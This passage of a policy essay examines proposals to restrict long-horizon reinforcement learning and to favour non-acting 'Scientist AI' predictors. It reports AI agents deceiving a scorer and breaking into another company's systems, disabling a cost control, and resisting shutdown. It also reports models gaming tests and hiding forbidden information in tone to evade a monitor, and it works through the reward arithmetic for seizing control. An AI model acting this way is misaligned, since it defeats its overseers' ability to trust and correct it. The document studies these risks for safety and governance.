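OpenAI's agents showed both problems in July 2026, when they tried to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed was reading their records and broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Containment is also getting harder, and a test environment that contained one generation of models may not contain the next. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

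Tests still catch many problems. For example, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents two weeks before the attack. Methods that read a model's internal activity might also work on an agent that behaves well only when observed. But Cohen's argument is about agents more capable than these, and no one can yet show that any test would be valid for them.

### The proposed ban

Cohen and colleagues apply their rule to long-term planning agents (LTPAs). An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans and rank them by how much it predicts they will advance a given goal over a long time horizon. Long-horizon RL agents are the main example in current research. Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable LTPAs and would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

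The definition covers some systems that would do no harm. Cohen says that although some LTPAs could in theory be "magnificent", nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but wouldn't. He would relax the ban as the science improves, and accepts that until then it would stop some harmless projects.

Cohen suggests deciding which systems are "sufficiently capable" by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimating the computation and training that would produce them. He calls a computation threshold crude, and the figures he mentioned ranged from somewhere above 10²⁰ operations to somewhere above 10³⁰. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects even a perfect imitator to act no more competently than those people. But he accepts that retraining an imitator towards another objective might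 unlock greater abilities. A regulator would therefore also have to monitor large imitation models.

Cohen and colleagues combine these controls on production with mandatory reporting, so that authorities can prevent unlawful development. To apply the definition, a regulator would need to know what the reward measures and over what period, which model the training starts from, and how much computation it will use. Developers would have to report this before training begins, because a ban on building a system is of little use once the system exists.

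The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommended a similar ban to governments before the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* defines LTPAs more loosely, as systems that can carry out complex strategies based partly on internal goals that their makers cannot see. An inspector would find it much harder to check for such goals than to check whether a developer designed a system to plan ahead, which is Cohen's criterion. But Cohen's wording would not cover a long-term planner that a developer produced without designing it to be one.

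### How far ahead is too far

A small calculation shows why the horizon matters. In RL, a reward k steps away is worth gᵏ times as much as the same reward now, where g is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for doing its task. It could instead spend five steps seizing control, earning nothing, and then give itself 1.1 per step forever.

Doing the task is worth 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1−g). Seizing control is worth 1.1g⁵/(1−g), because the first five rewards are missing. Seizing control is therefore worth more only if 1.1g⁵ is greater than 1, so g must exceed about 0.981. The quantity 1/(1−g) is also called the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent, and at this threshold it is about 53 steps.

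| Discount factor g | Value of doing the task | Value of seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 104.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,094.5 |

The same thing happens without discounting if training consists of episodes, which are separate attempts with a fixed end. In an episode of N steps, doing the task yields a total reward of N and seizing control yields 1.1 × (N−5), so seizing control yields more reward only in episodes longer than 55 steps.

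A horizon that is safe now can become unsafe as agents improve. If an agent needed only two steps to seize control, the critical effective horizon would fall from 53 steps to about 21. If the agent earned nothing after a failed attempt, seizing control would have to succeed more than 91% of the time to be worth trying, however much the agent valued the future. An agent too weak to succeed that often is therefore safe at any horizon in this example. This supports limiting the ban to capable systems, as Cohen and colleagues propose. Regulators would also have to tighten any cap on the horizon as agents became more capable.

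### Goals that outlast the training horizon

The calculation assumes that the agent cares about exactly the period over which its training counted rewards, but a trained network may not. Suppose a developer trains a system in 30-step episodes to keep a server running. "Keep the server running" and "keep the server running until step 30" earn the same reward in every episode, so training does not determine which goal the system learns. If it learns the broader goal and then works for months, the 30-step cap gives little protection.

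Language models already plan further ahead than the span their training objective covers. Pretraining scores a model on one word fragment at a time, yet it learns to write coherent paragraphs. In the July incident, some agents sacrificed their own tasks to help others. An agent that cared only about the reward in its own episode would have no reason to do this.

Developers can also chain short-horizon systems together. One copy of a model might plan the next 40 steps of a research project, carry them out and leave notes for the next copy, which does the same. No episode would exceed a cap of 50 steps, but the project could run to thousands of steps. If training never rewarded any copy for what happened after its own episode, none would have learned to prepare a takeover for later copies to carry out. However, each copy passes on the objective in its notes, and a capable model that reads them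 can plan towards it.

### Experiments on rewards and horizons

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct comparison of long and short horizons. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, had earlier argued that AI need not be goal-directed. The researchers trained the same models with ordinary RL and with MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL favours the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted reward expected from the next step onwards. MONA replaces the expected future reward with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

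In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same correct answer, and then wrote code that passed them. This earned high measured reward, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code. They ran each method ten times.

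In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher, whom the data favoured, had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and that an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, that model's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA model's decisions hardly changed.

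The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole under a camera. The camera ended the episode after one box, but an agent that blocked its view could score twice. Agents that looked one step ahead pushed in one box as intended. The further ahead agents looked, the more likely they were to block the camera.

Both kinds of training used the same rewards, so the longer horizon caused the cheating. However, Farquhar and colleagues built these settings so that a particular cheat would be rewarded, and the two settings with language models lasted only two steps. They also told the coding model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The experiments show that RL can find plans that exploit a flawed reward over several steps, but they did not test whether RL leads models to resist shutdown or seek power.

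Evidence from a different kind of RL points the other way. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The prompts covered behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself and pretending to share its developers' aims. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained this kind of reasoning.

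After the model learned from worked examples, the judge flagged 25% of its answers. A second stage, which trained the model to favour the better of two answers, raised the rate to 38% before RL began. The rate peaked at 46% after 200 steps of RL on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 12% in the final version. Between the first and final versions, 13 prompts stopped producing flagged answers and three started. Early results from a larger model in the same family showed a similar fall, from 36% to 22%.

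These results count against the claim that all RL steadily increases such reasoning. But the test measured only what a model wrote, and gave it no tools and no real opportunity to avoid shutdown. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues also cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned for longer, some answers may have ended before anything the judge would flag. Most importantly, RL on mathematics and coding problems mostly rewards single answers, while Cohen and colleagues are concerned about rewards for long sequences of actions.

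Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave agents real tools in seven simulated office and engineering jobs. In one, a cost-control system was about to stop a training run, and the agent could either save the run and ask for an extension or disable the control. Ten models did each job three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for 1,680 runs. Agents took shortcuts like disabling the control in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

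The blocked route resembles what OpenAI's agents faced, since many of them had impossible tasks. But the models tested with the blocked route were finished models from different companies, so we can't separate the effect of RL from that of the rest of their training using these results.

Studies of shutdown have the same limitation. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, cites research by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on how unfinished tasks cause some leading models to resist shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions explain much of the sabotage in an earlier shutdown experiment. A decisive study would train copies of one model on realistic agent work, some with long horizons and others with short ones, then give each copy a clear order to stop, but none of these experiments did that.

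The evidence therefore most strongly supports restricting flawed rewards that span several steps, and only weakly supports restricting RL as a whole. A well-aimed restriction would depend on how many steps a reward spans and what it measures.

### A cap on episode length

The simplest restriction would limit how long an episode can last. A regulator would measure the length in actions or hours, from the start of the episode to the last event that affects its reward. Hours are harder to manipulate, because a developer could define a week-long program run as one action.

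A developer could obey the letter of such a cap and still train for long-term results by changing the reward at the end of each episode. It could train a second model to predict long-term success, stop every episode after 20 steps, and use the second model's prediction as the agent's final reward. The prediction replaces V in the formula for ordinary RL, so the agent learns to pursue results far beyond step 20. Inspectors would have to check what the final reward is estimating as well as when the episode ends.

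Cohen has proposed a stricter design, in which the agent works in a sealed room with one person. The door opens only after the person presses a button that ends the episode. The agent gains nothing from events outside, because they cannot affect the reward for an episode that is over. A regulator could inspect this arrangement fairly easily. But Cohen concedes that an isolated agent could not interact quickly with the economy, which rules out most of the work companies want agents to do.

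### A cap on RL computation

A regulator could instead count the operations a developer uses for RL, including those that generate the model's attempts. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance proposals, describes chips that would count their own operations, keep secure logs of important training events, and stop working after a set amount of use unless someone supplied a new key.

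This cap would have to be separate from existing limits on total training compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so the run uses about 8 × 10²³ operations, only 8% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The easiest way around the cap is to rename the training. A developer can have a model attempt each problem 100 times, keep the attempts that succeed, and train the model to imitate them. This can be called imitation learning, but success still determines which behaviour the model learns. The developer could also buy transcripts from a company that has already done the RL, or spread the work over many small sites. The exemption for imitation learning would have to cover only the imitation of people, and regulators would need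 to check where the examples came from.

Computation is also a poor measure of the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe. A developer might use an enormous amount of it to train a model on single-answer mathematics problems, and far less to train an agent that is rewarded for a year's trading profits. The cap would restrict the mathematics training first. Osogami's objection to limits on training computation also applies, since agents get much of their ability from the computation they do while working.

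### A ban on rewards from real-world outcomes

Under this rule, a regulator would examine where each training reward comes from. It would forbid rewards based on profits, sales or clicks, and allow rewards from a program that checks a mathematical proof. The rule resembles consequence invariance, the property that training never rewards a model for the effects of its answers on the world.

Many rewards fall between these examples. A user's thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is a real person's reaction to what the system did, and training on it can teach flattery. An agent rewarded for writing code that passes tests in a closed environment has had no effect outside it, but has still learned to bring about a result by acting. Regulators would have to decide in advance whether the restriction covers each case, and the second includes much of the training behind coding agents.

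A developer could comply with a ban on rewarding real-world outcomes by rewarding simulated ones instead. It could collect a year of sales data, train a model to predict sales, and reward the agent for predicted sales. The agent would learn most of the behaviour it would have learned from real sales. The ban would also have missed the exercises OpenAI gave its agents, which were supposed to take place entirely inside closed environments.

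### Approval one step at a time

A rule based on MONA would require developers to train each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's approval. A regulator would check whether the training code passes back rewards from later steps and what information the overseer had when giving approval.

The second check is essential, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they changed the source of approval in the loan experiment. A frozen copy of a model, which no longer learned, finished each application, and they scored the first step by the result. The agent under training still looked only one step ahead, but it soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary, and the discrimination returned. A developer that took its approval scores from such trial runs would comply with the one-step rule but lose most of the rule's benefit.

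A developer could also make each step very large. If one step is writing 50,000 lines of code, the overseer cannot judge it, and any trick inside it counts as a single action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. An inspector could test this by planting faults in sample steps and counting how many the overseer finds.

Even full compliance leaves some dangers. An agent trained with MONA can still earn more reward by misleading its overseer about the current step. It can also cheat within one step, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Such tricks are often easier to spot than plans that span many steps, but they become harder to detect as the model becomes more capable than its overseer.

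### What developers would lose

A complete ban on RL would mean giving up large gains in capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that RL alone had raised its base model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Researchers disagree about what these gains consist of. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes one group that finds RL gives models new abilities, and another that finds it mostly makes them more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. If the second group is right, developers could recover part of the loss without RL. Suppose a model without RL solves a problem once in 50 attempts. A developer could run it several hundred times and use a program to pick out a correct answer. Each answer would require several hundred times as much computation, and the method would fail wherever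 no program can check the result.

The same paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns from rewards for final results needs exponentially many checks to improve much on the original model. For example, a model with an even chance of getting each step right would complete a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Feedback on every step avoids this problem, which suggests that step-by-step approval could sometimes make training more efficient.

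Each restriction would therefore affect a different range of training. A cap on episode length would leave most training in mathematical reasoning unaffected, because a model gives its answer in a single response, but it would hinder agents that learn by working on a project for hours. A cap on RL computation would affect all RL training. A ban on real-world rewards would allow training on mathematics and, depending on its wording, on code.

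How much performance developers lose by using MONA depends on whether an overseer can recognise a good plan in advance. In the loan experiment, MONA lost only the accuracy that came from discrimination, and in the coding experiment it improved the real results. But AlphaGo's 37th move baffled expert players, and Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Approval also takes labour. If people spent 20 seconds on each of 100 million training steps, they would need about 280 working years, so developers would probably use AI overseers for most steps and have people check a sample.

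Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current systems probably did not need MONA. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, because the harm AI could do was still limited and MONA would reduce performance immediately. They expected monitoring to become inadequate as systems grew more capable, since ordinary RL can teach an agent to evade detection rather than stop the forbidden behaviour.

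## Favouring systems that predict and explain but do not act

A developer that stopped rewarding its systems for results in the world would have to reward them for something else. One long-standing suggestion is accuracy. The system would answer questions as accurately as it could, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

An "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. Early work on oracles, such as a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, was mostly about how to contain a superintelligent one that might have goals of its own. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested "tool AI", which would work like a route planner that shows the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems, each doing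 a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of those services would act, but no single system would pursue long-term goals across all of them.

It is still hard to train a very capable oracle without giving it goals. The obvious method, using RL to reward the oracle for all its future predictions, fails for two reasons that Bengio gave in an interview published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in May 2026. The oracle can earn more reward by lying now so that people give it more computing power. It can also earn more by making the world simpler, because the world would be much easier to predict if people killed one another.

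Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a way round this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design mathematically. The aim is to train an oracle that is very unlikely to develop preferences, so that nobody has to contain one that does.

### How Scientist AI would learn

Scientist AI would train on much the same text as current language models, but the text would be labelled differently. An ordinary model learns to imitate the sentence "the Earth is flat". In Scientist AI's data, the same sentence would become a record that a certain source made this claim on a certain date. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems would appear in a separate form, as facts. If the internet filled up with pages about a flat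 Earth, the system would learn more about the people who write them, and its estimate of the Earth's shape need not change.

The labels also affect what a user can ask. If a user asks a language model whether a drug works, the answer is roughly what some kind of writer would say. A user of Scientist AI could instead ask the question in the factual form and get the probability that the drug works.

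Most subjects, such as psychology and politics, offer few verified facts to learn from. The design therefore requires the system to estimate whether x is true whenever the data record that somebody claimed x, because the truth of x is one possible reason for the claim. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system which has learned the factual form from mathematics and programs will use it correctly for questions about people, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments should test.

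The design centres on the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and gives a probability, Q(y | x). Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior belief on all the evidence. The target is Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. The prior favours shorter explanations.

For example, suppose 10% of the wells in a district are contaminated, and a resident is 80% likely to complain about a contaminated well and 20% likely to complain about a clean one. The system treats a complaint as evidence rather than as established fact, so a complaint raises the probability of contamination from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

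No computer can carry out this calculation over every possible explanation of the world, so Q only approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, helps by proposing relevant hypotheses. If someone asks whether a bridge will have to close, the Explainer might propose that its steel has corroded. The Predictor might put the chance of corrosion at 40%, and the chance of closure at 70% if the steel has corroded and 10% if it hasn't. The overall chance of closure is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%, and the user can see the hypothesis behind it. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral. It may produce misleading arguments as long as a neutral Predictor judges them, just as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

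Consequence invariance is supposed to keep the Predictor neutral. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then makes the prediction come true by throwing the game. Training would not reward Scientist AI for this, because its score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of past records. Developers would also have to avoid less obvious rewards. For example, they couldn't release several versions of the Predictor, see which made the most accurate forecasts in use, and keep that one. They could, however, add events after release to the dataset for a later training run, treating them as ordinary records. The Predictor could still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because those effects are facts about the world like any others.

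Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, under which training is consequence-invariant if swapping futures that are equally likely given the past does not change how it treats the predictor. In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right at each step, and the predictor's published forecasts affect the odds. A predictor trained this way cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as hard towards −5. But it could steer the marker back to 0, since that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. The property therefore rules out many kinds of steering, but not all.

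### One question from start to finish

LawZero gives the example of a user who enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The scaffold passes the statement to the Predictor, which estimates a 55% probability that the statement is true.

Before the user sees the 55% estimate, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event if the system releases that estimate and the probability if it releases nothing. LawZero supposes that the first is 30%. It gives no figure for the second, which we assume is 1%.

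The guardrail compares the two probabilities in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is large, although it is only a tenth of a percentage point. Here the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. If the designers have set the threshold at 0.1, the scaffold withholds the estimate and returns "noprediction".

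People have to choose the threshold, which Bengio regards as a decision for society. They also have to describe the harm, but can do so in ordinary language. If a description has several meanings and one of them makes the answer look dangerous, the estimated risk should go up and the guardrail should become more cautious. The comparison assumes that saying nothing is safe, which is reasonable in the toxin case but not when a nurse needs to know within a minute whether two drugs interact.

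### The 2026 safety bound

The guardrail relies on the same Predictor it is supposed to check. If the Predictor consistently underestimated harm, the guardrail would let its harmful answers through. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

They begin with a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. They then compare two ways of running the system. In one, it releases every answer that the guardrail allows, and in the other it never answers. A Predictor is dangerous if

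logit Pₙ(H | guarded answers) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers) > A,

where logit means log-odds and A is the largest increase in risk that the designers will accept over the whole deployment.

Next, they group all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, the training score that measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal posterior. In each band, some fraction of untrained networks with random parameters would be dangerous. R is the largest such fraction in any band. Training might make dangerous Predictors more common within a band than they were among the random networks, and C is the largest factor by which it does so. At every step of training, the theorem says,

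probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. With the same R and a C of a trillion, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out. The proof is short, because if no band contains more than a certain fraction of dangerous Predictors, neither do all the bands together. The result is therefore only as strong as the reasons for thinking R and C are small.

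Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users. Each user's conversations contain 100 critical moments, so the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the same direction. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

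A neural network's errors are not independent, since the same parameters produce all its answers. If the Predictor had wrongly learned that gradual flattery is harmless, that one misconception could cause most of the 10,000 errors. The chance of that many errors might then be closer to one in a hundred than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors hardly affect the training score, but reply that a false belief about harm would usually conflict with other evidence and so worsen the score. This reply is more convincing for flattery, which people have written about at length, than for a kind of harm that nobody has yet described.

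The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a network learn quickly also tended to make it underestimate harm. The theorem assumes that this effect is limited but doesn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing networks with similar scores to see whether anything visible to the training process predicts which of them are dangerous. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

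The ideal posterior must also be safe with its own guardrail in place. Many answers that each add a little risk can together add a lot. For example, with a threshold of 0.01, 1,000 related answers could raise the log-odds of harm by almost 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. A real deployment would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

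A simpler result does not require the assumption about C. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it is safe if the ideal posterior is safe. But every real training run stops before the Predictor reaches the ideal posterior.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers harm from goals hidden in the Predictor, but not harm from people who misuse an honest one. A poisoner and a toxicologist can ask the same question, and an accurate answer helps both. Someone who wanted a dangerous system could also remove the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control.

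For this reason, Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access will need restrictions. They suggest that a public version could accept only questions in the factual form and refuse questions about what an agent would do, such as which steps an expert chemist would take to make an illegal drug. A separate copy of the system would filter out other questions likely to cause serious harm.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. It measures risk by the ideal posterior, which is based only on the data. If no record suggests that a new solvent is poisonous, even a perfect Predictor could approve its use. Bengio and colleagues also set aside rigged datasets, interacting Predictors, and attacks through cleverly written questions. They expect the design to resist some attacks, because it would record "ignore previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote and not as an order, but they haven't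 shown this in practice.

The largest exclusion is the use of the Predictor inside an agent. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from building such an agent or give any assurance about how it would behave.

### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

Even a predictor with no goals can affect the world. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 5% chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the risk is 5%. If it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the risk is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone can't be the basis for choosing which one to publish.

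Bengio and colleagues deal with this by instead training the Predictor to estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced a particular number q, which has one correct answer for each q. The scaffold then looks for a number that stays accurate once announced. If several do, it chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to the least harm. Sometimes no number stays accurate, as when a forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere and prevents the jam. The scaffold then picks the number with the smallest error.

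This method moves the choice from the network to code that an auditor can read. But publishing 5% to keep depositors calm is still an action with a purpose, and whoever writes the rule will influence the result. The method also depends on accurate answers to the "what if we announced q?" questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe obtaining them as an open problem.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

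To explain a fraudulent email, the Predictor has to represent a fraudster with a plan. Some people worry that a system with many such representations could start to behave like one of the agents it represents, as language models often do when a prompt sets up a goal.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the email would appear in the data as something a person wrote, and the Predictor's task would be to explain it rather than continue it. If the best explanation of some evidence involved a hidden, hostile agent, the Explainer should include that agent, and the guardrail should treat the danger as real. A Predictor that left the agent out of its explanations would have to assign inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

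This works for beliefs that the system can express in words. A network may also hold information in a form that never reaches the Explainer, and researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues say they have solved only part of this problem. They rely on the safety bound for the rest, arguing that a concealed agent could do serious harm only through the coordinated errors they expect to be rare. Their reply is therefore no stronger than the case that R and C are small.

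### Discovery without experiments

Critics argue that a system that can't act will understand causes less well than an agent that can. For example, a barometer falls before a storm. Someone who only reads weather records might not be able to tell whether the falling needle causes the storm, but someone who moves the needle by hand will immediately find out that it doesn't.

Scientist AI would start with some protection against this, because its data would include the results of experiments that people and agents have already run. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training could include records of what happened after any agent took a certain action. A good predictor can also estimate which new experiments would be most informative. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally plausible. If one implies a 90% chance that a test will be positive and the other implies 10%, the test will probably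 show which is right. If both imply 50%, the test can't distinguish them. The system could rank the tests, a laboratory could run the best one, and the result could enter the next dataset.

How much this slows discovery depends on the field. If a cell culture takes three weeks to grow, a scientist who spends a minute deciding whether to grow it adds almost no delay. But a programmer's experiment may take less than a second, so waiting for a person to approve each one would take far longer than running them. Automating the approvals would save that time, but Bengio accepts that a system which chooses and runs its own experiments has become an agent. He would add a guardrail that checks each experiment for harm.

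Results from 2026 suggest that systems that do not act are at a disadvantage in fast-moving fields. That July, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software store, in an environment where they could try things and see what happened. A system that only made predictions might have correctly judged a flaw likely, but someone would still have had to find it. LawZero has published no comparable discovery by a Scientist AI.

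A fairer comparison would test prediction. SciPredict, a benchmark from Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tests how well language models predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Developers could give its questions to a Scientist AI and an ordinary model of equal size. If the Scientist AI predicted better, laboratories would have a reason to use it even if agents were better at running experiments.

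### Cost, performance and what exists so far

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. It would use the same kinds of neural network and nearly the same raw data, with only the training objective and the labelling changed, so developers could adopt improvements made elsewhere. A company that kept its existing agent and added an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor it would need roughly twice the computing power, though he thinks the monitor could be smaller because it would specialise in predicting harm.

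Bengio also expects the design to be more capable. An ordinary model's chain of thought can contain steps that don't support its answer, while the Explainer's hypotheses have to improve the prediction. A system that learns causes should also cope better with unfamiliar situations, because the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change. These arguments are reasons to run the experiment, but they are not experimental results. The programme's host, Rob Wiblin, doubted the claim because he thought companies would be investing more in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

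LawZero has released little experimental evidence. The July 2026 paper is entirely theoretical, and it lists what the labelling process must achieve without giving a finished algorithm. When Bengio recorded the interview in April, LawZero was planning to train a rough version of the system but had not yet done so. Fornasiere and colleagues say work on the components is under way and that they will test each one at increasing scale.

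Bengio said LawZero found early on that most of the open-weight models it tested scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training on anything. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to show that Scientist AI training preserves ability, because a lower score might only mean that a model has lost the effect of its benchmark-specific training.

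LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In the first, it would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective, measuring deception and ability as it trains. The second is cheaper and would produce a more useful system, but the theorem would not apply because it requires training from scratch. If deception fell steadily without a loss of ability, that would still be better evidence for most buyers than the theorem, because nobody can measure the theorem's key quantities.

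In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Bengio as "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals are possible. The theory gives that view some support, but it doesn't yet show that such a system would be good enough for anyone to choose it over an agent.

### Bengio's plan for agents

Bengio's next step for Scientist AI, after the guardrail, is to build an agent from the Predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose on that basis. Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that customers want agents, and said that his earlier talks had overemphasised systems without agency.

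Critics once objected that someone could easily turn an oracle into an agent. An agent with a guardrail searches for actions that the guardrail will approve, including ones it approves by mistake. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 100,000 harmful plans. An agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about ten that pass. If those plans are also the best way to reach the goal, the agent will choose one.

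Bengio's solution is to train together, in one network, the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates harm. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training would keep the agent away from plans whose harm it can't judge well. He believes the mathematics behind the safety bound can be extended to this design. However, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the July paper, lists such agents as current research and says the paper's argument doesn't cover them.

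A government that supports Scientist AI because it doesn't act should therefore decide in advance whether to support the agent too, since the two carry different risks even if they share a network and a name.

### What governments could do to favour prediction

Money is the simplest form of support. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio expected negotiations with governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. Wiblin put the leading companies' combined spending on data centres and training at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than 5,000 times what LawZero had raised. The gap in research spending is smaller, since many of those data centres serve customers, but a full-scale Scientist AI would still cost billions. Wiblin reports that some critics think the system will arrive too late to matter.

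Governments could fund this work in stages. The small experiments need only modest funding and public supercomputer time, and they would show whether the new objective reduces deception at a given level of ability. An independent body could write new test questions and keep them secret, which would avoid the problem LawZero found with existing benchmarks. A government could then use the results to decide whether to spend billions. Funding in stages keeps the initial commitment small and doesn't require agreement on what counts as an agent.

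Government purchasing could create demand for these systems before the technology is complete. A health ministry that wants to know which drugs are likely to cause side effects needs good probabilities. It doesn't need a system that can take actions such as sending emails. The ministry could ask suppliers for forecasts and check them against what happens. About one in ten of the events that a supplier rates at 10% should occur. Suppliers of ordinary models could also win these contracts, so to favour non-agentic designs, the ministry would have to add a condition about how the supplier trained the system.

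Lighter regulation would need such a condition as well. A chatbot without tools can't act on its own, but its training may still have led it to flatter users, so an exemption should depend on the training process. Bengio and colleagues warn that consequence invariance is hard to verify by questioning the finished system, so inspectors would need the training code and a record of how the developer chose between versions. The exemption should cover only rules that guard against systems with their own goals. A Predictor that can provide detailed information about toxins needs the same protection against misuse as any other model that can.

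A government could also require companies to place a non-agentic guardrail over their agents. LawZero expects non-agentic AI to be used this way first, and companies could keep using agents. The main advantage is that a guardrail trained differently from the agent would be less likely to make the same errors or to have a reason to hide them. A small monitoring model may be too weak to understand a capable agent, and a second copy of the agent may share its faults. Wiblin noted that Anthropic appeared to be using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos.

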